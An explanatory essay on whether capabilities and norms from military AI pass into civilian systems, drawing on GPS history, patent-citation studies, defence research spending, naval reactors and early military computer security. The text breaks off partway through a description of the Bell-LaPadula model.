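# Do capabilities and norms from military AI migrate into civilian systems?

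## What can pass from military to civilian AI, and by what routes

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to recognise objects in images, sort intelligence, steer vehicles and weapons, and plan operations. Armed forces have paid for computing research since the Second World War, and some of it, including early work on semiconductors and the internet, later led to ordinary civilian technology. Other military work, such as stealth aircraft, has led to little civilian technology. The question for AI is whether what armed forces build, and the rules and habits they follow in building it, later turn up in the AI that police forces, government offices and companies use.

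Capabilities and norms can move from military to civilian AI separately. A capability is something a system can do, such as recognise a face or follow a moving object. A norm is a shared rule or expectation about how people should build or use a system. Engineers can copy a capability once they have the code or the design, but this does not transfer the norms, which are part of an organisation's training, contracts and habits. A police force could buy an army's drone and keep its own rules about when to fly it. It could also adopt an army's habit of ranking people by how suspicious they look and do the ranking in an ordinary spreadsheet, which someone tracking only equipment would miss.

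Longo (2026) similarly argues in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms for soldiers and rescue workers, that procurement models, organisational routines and ideas of what counts as responsible action move between military, policing, border and humanitarian settings, along with algorithms and datasets.

### Terms

Spin-off is the transfer of a technology from military to civilian use. Spin-on is the reverse, and *A review on defense innovation* and some other works call it spin-in. A dual-use technology has both military and civilian applications. Patent researchers also use the term for a military invention that a later civilian patent cites.

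The microwave oven is a textbook spin-off. Branscomb (1990), in *Dual-Use Technologies*, a lecture to Japanese engineers, describes how Raytheon ended the Second World War with 15,000 employees and military work that was about to end. A Raytheon engineer who tested magnetron tubes, which generate microwaves, began to wonder what else their heat could be used for. The company sold a few expensive ovens to restaurants, then merged with a refrigerator maker that knew how to sell to households. The ovens took about 15 years to make a profit. Branscomb's example of spin-on is the MILVAX, a hardened military version of a commercial computer. It cost about 30 percent more than the original, whereas a purpose-built military machine might have cost ten times as much. It still sold poorly because the armed services were slow to accept commercial products.

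Three further terms concern what might migrate:

- Targeting autonomy is the degree to which a machine, without a person deciding, selects whom or what to act against and then acts. It is partly a capability (can the machine do this?) and partly a norm (do people let it?).
- Risk tolerance is how much error or harm an organisation accepts in return for a benefit such as speed.
- A design norm is a norm about construction and testing, for example a benchmark, an architecture or a security requirement.

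### Two civilian destinations

"Civilian" covers two very different kinds of user. A civilian security agency is a non-military body with coercive powers, such as a police force or an immigration service. The commercial market consists of firms that sell to one another and to the public.

Security agencies do work that resembles some military work, and Coyne and Hall's *Tyranny Comes Home* offers a theory of why military methods should reach them, called the boomerang effect. A government that intervenes abroad can experiment there with new ways of controlling a population, and under certain conditions it later brings those methods home. Hall (2023), in *Implications for foreign intervention for domestic institutions*, sorts the channels into two groups, people (and the organisations they change) and physical equipment. An earlier paper by Coyne and Hall, *Perfecting Tyranny*, applies the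 theory to domestic surveillance and to SWAT teams, the heavily armed units of US police forces. These two cases can show that the mechanism operates, but not how often. According to Reason's *How Foreign Policy Changes Domestic Policy*, Coyne and Hall hold that the effects are neither automatic nor instantaneous, and that a country can sometimes reverse them at a cost.

Commercial customers can refuse to buy from firms that do military work, which changes those firms' incentives. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) draws on interviews with people at AI firms about working for the US Department of Defense. No interviewee called the ethics of military use an absolute deal breaker. One expected a firm to lose access to the commercial market if its AI contributed to killing, even indirectly, such as through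 image recognition for surveillance. Others said their firms considered how commercial customers would react. These are expectations, not measured losses of sales. If they are right, a military record could make a product harder to sell to commercial customers, even if it appeals to police chiefs.

### Routes

A route is the means by which something moves between sectors. The main ones, with an example of each, are:

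- People. Branscomb thought that technologies flow mainly through people rather than documents. He argued that defence money had taught US engineering schools to prize sophisticated function over cost and ease of manufacture, so that civilian employers had to retrain the graduates.
- Funding. Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, cites the university research base that Cold War defence spending helped to build, which went on to produce civilian inventions and new firms.
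- Purchases. In the 1950s and 1960s Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, would buy the first copy of each new supercomputer from IBM and Control Data.
- Contract terms. In 2026 a proposal emerged to extend to civilian agencies the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use an AI system for every legal purpose, whatever the supplier's own restrictions.
- Standards. Air forces and airlines around the world buy jet fuel to common specifications.
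- Surplus equipment. US police departments have received armoured vehicles that the armed forces no longer needed.
- Software and data. A contractor that wrote a program for sorting battlefield intelligence could sell it to an immigration service with its categories of suspicion still inside.
- Model weights, the numbers that a neural network acquires in training. A developer can adapt one set of weights for a defence ministry and for the public.

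Norms seem most likely to spread from military to civilian AI through people and contract terms. Model weights and surplus vehicles mostly transfer capabilities, though weights may also carry norms if training has fixed what the model will refuse to do.

According to Branscomb, even when a route is open, the receiving side needs a legal right to the information, enough experience to absorb it, and an opportunity to apply it. He thought that two of these were often present without the third, and that very little then resulted from the connection.

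### Why one might expect little to pass

The classic case for weak transfer is a book that Branscomb wrote with several others soon after his lecture. Branscomb, Carter and colleagues (1992), in *Beyond Spinoff*, described American innovation as "two coupled but largely distinct systems", one that government finances and manages and one that answers to private markets. Schmid's summary of the book lists seven contrasts between them, covering everything from the reason for starting a design to the sharing of technology. The ones that matter most here are these:

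| | Military system | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets requirements | The government buyer, in a specification | Firms, through repeated feedback from customers |
| Product cycle | Decades | One year to a handful of years |
| Production | Low volume | High volume |
| Priorities | High performance, even at high cost | Performance at a price that customers will pay |
| Secrecy | Classification, export controls and special rules on intellectual property | Firms can share or license what they choose |

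Each contrast leaves one of Branscomb's requirements unmet. Secrecy removes the legal right to the information. Separate engineering cultures mean that a commercial team may lack the experience to absorb a military design. A component that meets a military specification may be too expensive for any civilian product. Government accounting rules add to the separation because learning to comply with them is expensive, so the same few contractors stay in the business for decades. Military and civilian work can be sharply separated even within one company, as at IBM, which kept its government contract work in a division that brought in 2.7 percent of its revenue.

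The account has exceptions, which its proponents acknowledged. At Hughes, one team of engineers built both military and commercial communications satellites. Schmid's own patent data also fit the account poorly, since he found no significant difference in how fast military and civilian inventions spread. It may apply less well to AI for two further reasons. It contrasts armies with markets, but a police department fits neither category, since it is a government buyer that wants some of the same functions as an army. The account also assumes that the two sectors buy different products, which is a weaker assumption when a ministry and a bank can license the same language model.

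The prediction should be even stronger for norms. If the two systems differ in culture, a military habit has to replace an existing civilian one, while a military component only has to fit into the civilian system.

### A test for migration

Resemblance proves little. An army and a delivery company that both want a drone to avoid trees may arrive at similar software without either having learned from the other. To say that a norm migrated, one needs evidence for four things:

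1. The norm was military first.
2. It appeared later in civilian use.
3. There is a traceable route between the two.
4. It would probably not have arisen anyway.

The same test works for capabilities. Dates and documents can usually establish whether the military had a capability first and whether civilians adopted it later. Tracing the route requires contracts, career records or code. Whether the capability would have arisen anyway is a matter of judgement, and the best available evidence is usually what civilians were building independently at the time.

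### The test applied to satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a good first case because the capability passed into civilian use but one of its norms did not. GPS satellites broadcast the time and their own orbits, and a receiver that picks up at least four of them can calculate its position. The US Department of Defense approved the programme in December 1973 and began launching development satellites in 1978. In *The Global Positioning System*, a study for the White House, Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) put the cost at over $10 billion across two decades. The programme's managers won support from the armed services largely by promising more accurate bombing.

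The military funded GPS and built it primarily for military use, but never meant it to be exclusively military. A memo of April 1973 required its designers to consider civil needs, and the Pentagon announced a policy of civil access in 1981. Pace and colleagues repeat a popular story that President Reagan opened GPS to civilians after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. Weeden (2025), in a history of GPS policy, found that Reagan's statement was not backed by any directive that changed the programme. Weeden's account fits the documents better.

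GPS reached civilians through an open broadcast and a published specification that let any manufacturer build a receiver without paying a fee. Surveyors adopted it first, in the mid-1980s. Few satellites were in orbit then, but surveyors could wait for enough of them to pass overhead, and the method cost a fifth to a tenth as much as conventional surveying. By May 2000, GPS had more than 4 million users worldwide, according to the White House fact sheet *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000). Some technology also passed from civilian to military use. When the Gulf War began, the Pentagon was short of military receivers and bought thousands of civilian ones, which made up close to 90 percent of those the troops used.

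Civilians would probably have had satellite navigation without military funding, but later. European governments had been interested in it since the 1980s, and in 1999 the European Union started its own system, Galileo. Galileo is imperfect evidence, though, because one motive for it was independence from GPS. Pace and colleagues also judged a private system infeasible unless its owner could shut out users who did not pay. Military spending therefore probably gave civilians the capability years earlier than they would otherwise have had it, and free of charge.

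The norm was that civilians should get a worse GPS signal than soldiers. Under a feature called selective availability, the Air Force added error to the public signal so that enemies could not use it for precise attacks. Leick's *SA Discontinued* explains that the operators did this by altering the orbit data that the satellites broadcast and by making the satellites' clocks jitter.

Civilian agencies worked against this norm rather than adopting it. The Coast Guard began building a network of ground stations at known positions, which could measure the error and broadcast corrections. The Department of Transportation planned to send corrections from satellites, so one federal department was spending money to undo the work of another. The military had switched the feature off during the Gulf War because its troops were relying on civilian receivers. A presidential policy of March 1996 promised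 to end the degradation within ten years. *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000), issued on 1 May 2000, announced that it would stop at midnight. The Secretary of Defense had recommended the decision. According to threat assessments, it would do minimal harm to national security, and the military had shown that it could deny GPS signals in a single region instead.

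*Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* gave the official forecast that accuracy would improve from within 100 metres to within 20. Both figures were better at a fixed station in Kentucky. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports that 95 percent of positions there fell within 45.0 metres on 1 May and within 6.3 metres on 3 May. The station used a two-frequency receiver that corrected for distortion in the upper atmosphere, so an ordinary user would have got somewhat less accurate positions. In September 2007 the government decided to buy the next generation of satellites without the feature, according to its page *Selective Availability*.

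The capability passes the four-part test, though it might have arisen anyway. The norm of degradation fails the civilian-use part, because civilians were subject to it for years but no civilian body adopted it as its own practice. The difference between being subject to a norm and adopting it matters for every later case.

Civil aviation adopted GPS without adopting the military's tolerance for risk. In the Gulf War, soldiers attached GPS receivers to helicopter instrument panels, sometimes with tape. When the Federal Aviation Administration approved GPS for civil flights in 1993, it allowed it only as a supplement and required pilots to keep monitoring another source of navigation.

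A military priority may still have made civilian GPS more vulnerable to interference. Weeden argues that the Pentagon had a reason not to harden the civil signals against attack because it wanted to be able to deny GPS to enemies in wartime. US export controls still restrict sales of receivers with well-known protections against jamming and false signals. He cites a 2024 count of more than 1,500 flights a day suffering interference, mostly near conflict zones. It is hard to say how much of this vulnerability comes from military priorities. Governments also placed their civil signals in the same or similar frequency bands so that civilian users could access several systems with one receiver, which made the signals easier to jam together.

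## What patents and research budgets show about direction and speed

Famous spin-offs such as GPS make transfer look more common than it is, because historians write more readily about military inventions that came into wide civilian use than about those that never left the laboratory. To get a fairer sample, some economists examine tens of thousands of patents and check which later inventions cite military ones. Others study how companies' research changes when a defence ministry spends more.

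### Citations as a trace of transfer

Patent applicants and examiners must list the earlier patents that bear on whether an invention is new. Each listing in a later patent counts as a forward citation for the earlier one. Schmid illustrates this with two inventions from 2010. Later patents cited a Raytheon invention once and a US Navy invention three times, so by this measure the Navy's invention spread further. Researchers usually group the patents that protect one invention in different countries into a patent family and count each family once.

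When a civilian patent cites a military one, some knowledge has probably crossed between the sectors, although an examiner can add a citation to a patent that the inventor had never heard of. *Dual use inventions* (Caviggioli, De Marco and colleagues, 2022) mentions a survey of inventors in which only about half of the links between citing and cited patents reflected a real flow of knowledge.

Patent citations also miss many transfers from military to civilian use. Governments keep some sensitive inventions secret, and companies often prefer trade secrets to patents. A firm that buys a military component and puts it in a product may have nothing new to patent.

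The patent figures are evidence about capabilities but not norms, because nobody patents a rule about when to fire or a tolerance for false alarms. Schmid limited his study to hardware and left out doctrine, tactics and organisation, partly because technology and doctrine change each other, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

### Military and civilian patents from the same organisations

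Schmid collected 17,735 patent families, 2,112 of them military, from the 35 organisations that filed the most military patents between 2006 and 2010. Contractors such as Raytheon and Boeing also patent civilian inventions, so he could compare the two kinds of work within a similar set of organisations. His regression controlled for the year, the number of technical classes an invention fell into, the number of earlier patents it cited and the number of countries in which its owner sought protection.

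Military patents received about 3 percent fewer citations than comparable civilian patents (the coefficient was −0.0315 in a model of the logarithm of citations). The average patent family had 2.32 citations, so the gap was less than a tenth of a citation. It was not statistically significant (the t-statistic was −0.70, and significance requires about 2 in either direction).

Schmid's result is not statistically significant, but there could still be a real difference. His figures imply a 95 percent range from about 11 percent fewer citations for military inventions to about 6 percent more, which rules out a large shortfall in this group but not a moderate one. When he left out US patents, the estimated shortfall grew to about 10 percent, with a range from 21 percent fewer citations to 2 percent more. Military inventions may therefore spread less well outside the United States, though the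 data are inconclusive.

The result is only limited evidence about spin-off. Schmid counted citations from military patents too, including those from the same company, so a missile patent cited by many other missile patents and no civilian ones would still count as widely diffused. His civilian patents also came from organisations that do a lot of military work. If outsiders rarely build on anything these organisations patent, their civilian and military inventions would spread equally badly, and the regression would show no difference. The finding is some evidence against the account of two largely separate systems, but it does not refute it.

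Schmid thinks that barriers between the military and civilian systems exist, but he suggests that they are offset because military money goes disproportionately into general-purpose technologies, which have so many uses that they spread anyway. He takes the idea from Ruttan's book *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, which argues that aircraft, computers, semiconductors, nuclear power, satellite communications and the internet would all have arrived much later without defence funding. Ruttan estimated, for example, that the first web browser would have appeared in 2002 instead of 1990. Such dates are informed guesses, and Schmid left his explanation for others to test.

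### How often civilians build on military inventions

Caviggioli and colleagues measured spin-off more directly, by checking which military inventions later civilian patents cited. They gathered 63,615 military patent families filed between 2002 and 2012. A family qualified if it had a weapons classification, if it belonged to a military agency or to a firm with at least half its revenue from weapons, or if its text contained military keywords. The team excluded Chinese filings because they were too hard to sort by company.

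Later patents had cited 61 percent of these families. Of the cited families, 27 percent had only civilian citations and 41 percent had both civilian and military ones, so 68 percent had at least one civilian citation. Under the study's definition, these are dual-use, and they make up about 42 percent of all the military inventions (68 percent of 61 percent, allowing for rounding).

Counting a military invention as dual-use after a single civilian citation raised this figure, since the citation counted even if an examiner had added it and it led to nothing. Excluding citations from any company on the team's lists of arms producers lowered it, since a Boeing patent for an airliner could not make a military invention dual-use. The 42 percent is best read as the share of military inventions cited at least once in a civilian patent from outside those companies.

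Military influence is easy to recognise in some civilian patents. An Amazon drone patent cites Lockheed and Northrop Grumman, and a Microsoft patent for augmented-reality glasses also cites Lockheed. A Tesla patent for a shield for a car's battery pack builds on inventions for armoured vehicles.

The share of military inventions that civilians had cited varied widely by technical field. The field that includes weapons and ammunition held 43 percent of the military inventions, but civilians had cited only 26.3 percent of those in this field, the lowest share of any field. In electrical engineering, which includes computing and communications, the share was 64.1 percent. A better way to process a signal has many more uses outside an army than a better gun sight does. AI is much closer to signal processing than to gun sights, so these figures give some reason to expect military AI to pass into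 civilian use more easily than military technology in general.

Over time, dual-use cases became more frequent in fields related to electrical engineering and less frequent in mechanical engineering and chemistry. Between 2002–05 and 2006–09, their number rose by 30.2 percent in computer technology, 18.4 percent in control systems, 15.3 percent in digital communication and 14.9 percent in audio-visual technology. It fell by 20.6 percent in the field that includes weapons, 17.3 percent in optics and 14.1 percent in telecommunications. Across all fields, military inventions became less likely to receive a civilian citation. Recent patents have had less time to collect citations, which alone would produce an apparent decline, but the decline remained in survival models that allow for this. The team suggests that military inventions were becoming more specialised or more complex.

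The share of military inventions that civilians had cited also differed by country. It was 64.7 percent for inventions first filed in the United States and 5.0 percent for those first filed in Russia. The paper links the Russian figure to a Soviet tradition of keeping military and civilian research apart, in which officials regarded any civilian use as a lucky side effect. American defence agencies, it notes, instead funded basic research at leading universities. If this explanation is right, how much passes into civilian use depends on how a government organises its research as well as on the technology.

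### How long it takes

Among the inventions that were cited, the first civilian citation came after an average of 1,309 days, or about three years and seven months, and the first military citation came after 1,294 days. There may still be a barrier even though the difference is only 15 days. Each average leaves out the inventions that never received that type of citation. There are also far more civilian patents than military ones, so the first civilian citation should usually have come sooner if there were no barrier.

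The averages also vary widely by field. In the field that includes weapons, the first military citation came 402 days before the first civilian one, while in biotechnology it came 531 days after. The first civilian citation from the same country came about six months earlier than the first from abroad.

A patent citation dates from when another inventor files for a patent, which may be long before a product makes money, as happened with the microwave oven. An estimate of three to four years therefore describes how fast knowledge spreads between engineers, and civilian users would normally wait longer.

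### Which direction carries more

Researchers who compared the two directions have reached opposite conclusions. Acosta, Coronado and colleagues (2020), in *Civil-Military Patents and Technological Knowledge Flows into the Leading Defense Firms*, studied 71 of the world's largest defence firms and concluded that spin-off (military to civilian) was much more intense than spin-on (civilian to military). Of the firms' 6,638 citations to military knowledge, 738 (11.1 percent) appeared in civilian patents. Of their 232,561 citations to civilian knowledge, 375 (0.16 percent) appeared in military patents.

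The two percentages are not comparable because about 94 percent of the firms' patents were civilian and only about 2 percent were military, which left very few military patents that could cite civilian work. If the firms had cited earlier work without regard to its type, civilian patents would have made about 94 percent of the citations to military knowledge, and military patents about 2.3 percent of the citations to civilian knowledge. The observed figures are 12 percent and 7 percent of those levels. Relative to these levels, spin-off is still greater than flow in the other direction, but by less than two to one instead of seventy to one, and both are much lower than chance would produce.

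Caviggioli, De Marco and Scellato (2020) found the opposite in a much larger sample in *Investigating the capabilities and the competitiveness of the EU*, a report for the European Commission's research centre. They searched 10 million patent families from 2002 to 2015, of which 85,034 were military. Military patents cited four times as many civilian inventions as civilian patents cited military ones. Adjusting for the number of patents that could have done the citing lowered the ratio only to 3.6.

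Some of that surplus arises because the method counts cited inventions. One military patent that cites ten civilian inventions counts as ten cases of spin-on, while ten civilian patents that cite one military invention count as one case of spin-off. Spin-off cases therefore can't outnumber military inventions, whereas the limit for spin-on is the number of civilian inventions, which is in the millions. This makes the ratio of four to one weak evidence about which direction matters more. Both datasets do show that knowledge was moving both ways well before the current wave of AI.

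The report for the Commission found that military inventors were relying more on earlier weapons technology and other core military fields, which supplied 14.2 percent of their sources in 2002–08 and 17.2 percent in 2009–15. Computer technology was the notable exception among civilian fields, because military inventors drew on it more too. IBM, Samsung and Microsoft owned the most civilian inventions that later found a military application. Overall, military and civilian invention seem to have been drifting apart, while growing closer in computing, the field from which AI comes.

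### What defence spending does to company research

Researchers use patent citations to trace inventions that already exist, and spending data to test whether military money causes companies to invent more. Causation is hard to establish because the Pentagon may give contracts to firms that were about to become more inventive anyway.

Draca (2013), in *Reagan's Innovation Dividend?*, used changes in military spending that no single firm could control. He matched the Pentagon's main contracts from 1966 to 2003 with the accounts and patents of publicly listed US companies. When the government decided to buy many more missiles in the military build-up of the 1980s, companies that already specialised in missiles received more money for reasons unrelated to their own research. The method assumes that firms did not influence which products the Pentagon bought, and Draca found no sign that firms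 in concentrated industries could do so.

In the simpler estimates, a company whose defence contracts grew by 10 percent produced about 0.7 percent more patents and spent about 0.7 percent more of its own money on research. Estimates based on outside changes in spending were higher. The effect on patents was about twice that of an equal increase in civilian sales, and the extra patents were not of lower quality, judging by how often others cited them. At its peak in the early 1980s, defence procurement accounted for 11.4 percent of the growth in patenting, although defence made up only about 4 percent of the companies' sales.

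Draca's results show that military purchases make contractors more inventive, but not that civilians benefit, because his patent counts include military inventions. A defence boom can also raise the price of engineers and laboratories, so that civilian firms do less research, and a study of contractors would miss that loss. Civilian benefit also depends on the type of research. From 1956 to 2005, about 80 percent of the Pentagon's research money went to developing particular systems and less than 5 percent to basic research, which has the widest range of uses.

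Security concerns can also change civilian research without a defence ministry contract. Gao and Ding (2026), in *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure*, analysed the language of 17,952 funding records in Estonia from 2000 to 2019. After war began in eastern Ukraine in 2014, the descriptions used more vocabulary typical of dual-use technology, with some of the strongest changes in computer science, energy and engineering. Explicit talk of war did not increase. Estonia had other reasons to worry about security, including cyberattacks in 2007, so the timing alone does not prove that the war caused the change. If it did, a military priority reached civilian laboratories through projects that no budget would label as defence, and comparing defence and civilian spending would miss it.

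### Patents on AI itself

Few researchers have looked for transfers of AI specifically. In *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022) searched patents from European Union countries between January 2008 and June 2018. (Stefka Schmid, the lead author, is not the Jon Schmid who compared defence contractors.) They counted patents in the main class for AI methods as civilian and patents in the classes for weapons and ammunition as military. None of the 2,438 citations in the sample connected the two groups in either direction.

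They then sorted the companies that filed the German patents into civilian and defence, because a defence firm can patent AI unrelated to weapons. The result was nearly the same. Civilian companies cited a defence company's patents in three cases, and one defence company, Airbus, cited another, Lockheed Martin. The arms maker Rheinmetall cited its own patents 231 times.

This absence is striking, but the search covered the field where transfer to civilian use was least likely to appear. The larger study by Caviggioli and colleagues found that civilians cite weapons and ammunition less than any other military field. Software that helps an analyst search drone footage, or a radar that learns to tell birds from aircraft, might not be classed as a weapon. Companies can also protect AI as a trade secret or rent it from another firm as a service, which leaves no patent. The data end in 2018, before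 large language models became commercial products. The study is good evidence that patents are a poor way to track AI, but much weaker evidence that AI does not move from military to civilian use.

The same authors also examined norms, which is unusual. They read 13 documents from Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute with both military and civilian departments. Descriptions of military projects put more weight on robustness, accuracy and the quality of information, while those of civilian projects put more on explainability, a person's ability to understand how the system reached its result. A project on self-driving cars in cities stressed explainability most, perhaps because such a car has to satisfy a wide range of users. Unexpectedly, awareness of the surroundings, a typical military concern, was more prominent in the civilian projects.

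At this institute, design norms seem to have depended on a system's purpose, even though the same organisation did both kinds of work. That fits the expectation that norms transfer less readily than capabilities, but the evidence is thin. The authors say their 13 documents are not representative, and a comparison at one moment cannot show whether a norm had moved from one department to the other years earlier.

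### From spin-off to spin-on

The argument that AI now moves mainly from civilian to military use relies more on research funding than on patents. Reuven (2023), in *The Shift in Technological Innovation*, dates the reversal to the 1990s. In the United States, government and private research spending were similar until the late 1980s, after which private spending rose to as much as four times the government's. Reuven attributes the change to smaller defence budgets after the Cold War, the rise of start-ups, and the growth of internet companies. He writes that each of the five largest technology companies spends more than three times as much on research as the most research-intensive defence firms, such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

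Reuven's essay gives no references, and other figures suggest a smaller change in defence research overall. According to Draca, the Pentagon's share of all US research spending peaked at around 30 percent in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Schmid puts the share of defence research at nearly 20 percent in the mid-2010s. Armed forces still pay for a great deal of research, but no longer for most of the work on AI.

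According to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, companies have paid for most AI and developed it for civilian customers, whereas governments funded earlier military technologies for national security. The same work found that the Pentagon was far behind commercial firms in using AI, and that its own purchasing rules were among the main obstacles. Those rules favour fixed requirements, while firms that build machine-learning systems prefer to revise a product repeatedly with its users.

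European engineers describe a similar direction, from civilian to military use. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that armed forces should adapt methods which engineers have already proved in cars, factories and energy networks. The authors have an interest in this conclusion, because they work at fortiss, a Munich research institute that offers its services for this kind of adaptation. Their account of the practical problem is still informative. Governments have bought defence equipment on cycles of 10 to 20 years, while the software and AI inside it may need changes within days or hours. They propose a continuous cycle of design, testing, release and monitoring, which is standard practice in commercial software. If armed forces adopt it, a design norm will have moved from civilian to military use along with the technology.

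Sofia and colleagues also say that before a military could use civilian technology, developers would have to test it against an enemy who jams its communications and feeds it false data, and then certify it for those conditions. AI capabilities that appear first in the military most likely come from these adaptations. A claim that AI has migrated from an army to a police force or a company will therefore often be about a modification, such as navigation that works without GPS, and seldom about the underlying model, which was probably civilian to begin with. The small consumer drones that soldiers have adapted for war are the clearest example.

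Dual-use AI may make the direction of transfer harder to define. A system designed for military and civilian customers at the same time is neither a spin-off nor a spin-on, although a setting, safeguard or contract term can still move from one customer to the other. Chatham House (2026) counts the growth of dual-use AI among the forces pushing more countries to develop their own AI.

China's government has pushed for exchange in both directions for decades, and Xi Jinping has made the policy, called military-civil fusion, a national priority. *Guns and butter* tests how well this works, using 116,097 defence patents published between 2012 and 2022. Within each country, it counts the civilian patents that defence patents cite and the later patents that cite those defence patents. China produced large knowledge flows but less efficiently, and the US defence sector had a lasting advantage in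 drawing on its country's civilian technology. The author accepts that the measure is noisy. It also covers only citations, so it would miss finished software that the Chinese military buys from a commercial AI firm.

*AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) reports that private firms in both countries rely heavily on knowledge from outside the private sector. In China, private firms cited patents from state-owned enterprises about 12 percent more often in AI than in other fields. Many state-owned enterprises have no military business, so this is at most indirect evidence of spin-off. But it does mean that a private Chinese company's AI product can depend on research that the state paid for.

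## Submarine reactors and military computer security: one design adopted, one refused

Patent counts cannot explain why a civilian industry adopts one military design and refuses another. Two American Cold War programmes provide an example of each. The US Navy chose a type of nuclear reactor for its submarines, and most of the world's nuclear power stations now use that type. The Department of Defense wrote security requirements for computers and expected commercial customers to want them too, but hardly anyone bought machines that met the strictest ones.

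### From the submarine to the power station

A reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away from its uranium fuel. Most types also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more uranium atoms. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both jobs. The main alternatives in the 1950s used graphite as the moderator and gas as the coolant, or used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Both could run on natural uranium, but a light-water reactor needs enriched uranium because ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons. The United States could supply enriched uranium because it had already built enrichment plants for its bombs.

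The naval programme began with no budget and no formal requirement. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Hyman Rickover, who led the programme, drafted a letter saying that the Navy should pursue a nuclear submarine by the mid-1950s. Admiral Nimitz, the head of the Navy, signed it on 5 December 1947. Rickover's engineers needed a reactor small enough for a submarine's hull. Cooling the reactor with water allowed a compact core, and naval engineers already understood pumps and steam. The Navy also paid for a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which burns on contact with water, and put it in a submarine called *Seawolf*. The sodium reactor had trouble with leaks, and the Navy later replaced it with a water-cooled one like that in *Nautilus*, which had first gone to sea under nuclear power in January 1955.

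In 1953 the Eisenhower administration cancelled a larger reactor that Rickover's group was designing for an aircraft carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear technology, then had the group turn its work into a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Westinghouse, which had built the reactor for *Nautilus*, also built this one, and a Pittsburgh utility contributed the site and some of the money. Shippingport began supplying electricity in December 1957. Its power cost far more than coal power, but the project gave American companies practice in building a civilian plant.

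Commercial orders came in the 1960s. In December 1963 General Electric, which also built naval reactors, agreed to supply a light-water plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price, and Westinghouse made similar offers. Both companies lost a lot of money on these early contracts, but the low prices helped persuade American utilities to order dozens more plants.

The US government also helped with exports. Under a 1958 agreement with Euratom, the European nuclear community, it offered loans and a guaranteed supply of enriched fuel for American-designed power stations. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969 and began building a large fleet under a Westinghouse licence. Britain stayed with gas cooling until the 1980s, while Canada developed and exported heavy-water reactors. Light-water reactors now make up more than four-fifths of the world's operating power reactors.

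### Head start or merit

Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, calls this outcome technological lock-in. If a technology gets cheaper or better the more people use it, an early lead can become permanent, even for an inferior design. He writes that light water is considered inferior to other reactor types and attributes its dominance largely to the Navy's early adoption and heavy development.

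An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first light-water plant costs 100, the first plant of a rival type costs 90, and the cost of either type falls by 10 percent each time the number built doubles. If a navy pays for the early light-water plants, the eighth costs about 73. A utility choosing then will prefer it to the first rival plant at 90. The eighth rival plant would cost about 66, but nobody builds it because no single utility gains by paying for the first seven.

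Defenders of light water reply that it won on merit. Water is cheap, the power industry had long experience with steam, and a compact core needs less material. In most light-water designs, the nuclear reaction also slows down if the water boils away. Britain's later gas-cooled plants made the alternative look worse. Dungeness B, ordered in 1965, first produced electricity in 1983.

France's decision in 1969 does little to settle whether light water won on merit. The French gave up their own design despite strong patriotic reasons to keep it, but light water had already benefited from two decades of American development, so it would have looked cheaper whether or not it was inherently better. Canada's reactors show that a rival design could work well for a country willing to pay for its development. Cowan's argument is harder to reconcile with later construction costs, which rose in the United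 States and France as utilities built more plants. It can still hold if buyers in the 1960s expected costs to fall, or simply preferred a design that others had already tried.

The light-water reactor easily meets the first three parts of the test for migration: the military used it first, civilians adopted it later, and the same engineers and companies built both versions. It is harder to say whether the design would have arisen anyway. Civilian engineers would probably have built some light-water plants without the Navy, since the design has advantages, but it is much less certain that the type would have taken most of the world market.

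Civilian plants inherited the Navy's compact core. Compactness matters much less on land than in a submarine, and it reduces safety. Fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and a compact core can overheat within hours if its cooling fails. A large graphite core warms more slowly because the graphite absorbs heat. Civilian light-water plants therefore depend on emergency cooling systems, and they came to depend on them more as utilities ordered reactors many times more powerful than the one in *Nautilus*. Civilian plants did not inherit the Navy's highly enriched fuel, which lets a submarine run for many years without refuelling.

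The submarine reactor design reached civilian use through companies and subsidies within three years of *Nautilus* going to sea, but the Navy's norms for running reactors took two decades longer to spread. Rickover closely controlled the training and selection of his crews, an approach reflected in the subtitle of Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), "The Discipline of Technology". American utilities had no common equivalent until the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 showed them why they might want one. They then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to set standards and inspect plants. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of *Nautilus* and brought some of the Navy's discipline with him.

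### A military definition of computer security

The computer security programme began with a problem that most businesses did not have. By the late 1960s, one computer could serve many people at separate terminals. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command flew mostly unclassified cargo and passenger missions but occasionally had to classify one. It wanted to handle all its missions on one computer that staff without security clearances could also use. In 1970, an expert panel warned that no existing technology could do this securely (Lipner, 2015, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*).

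Repairing existing systems did not seem promising. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that when the government had specialists try to break into computers, serious attempts seemed always to succeed, even after expensive repairs. Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who led much of the work, wanted a mathematical definition of security so that an evaluator could check a system against it instead of trying to imagine every possible attack.

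David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, supplied the most influential definition between 1972 and 1976. Their model gives each user and program a clearance and each file a classification, and it has two main rules:

- **No read up.** A user or program may read a file only if its clearance is at least as high as the file's classification.
- **No write down.** A program that has one file open for reading may write to another only if the second file's classification is at least as high as the first's.

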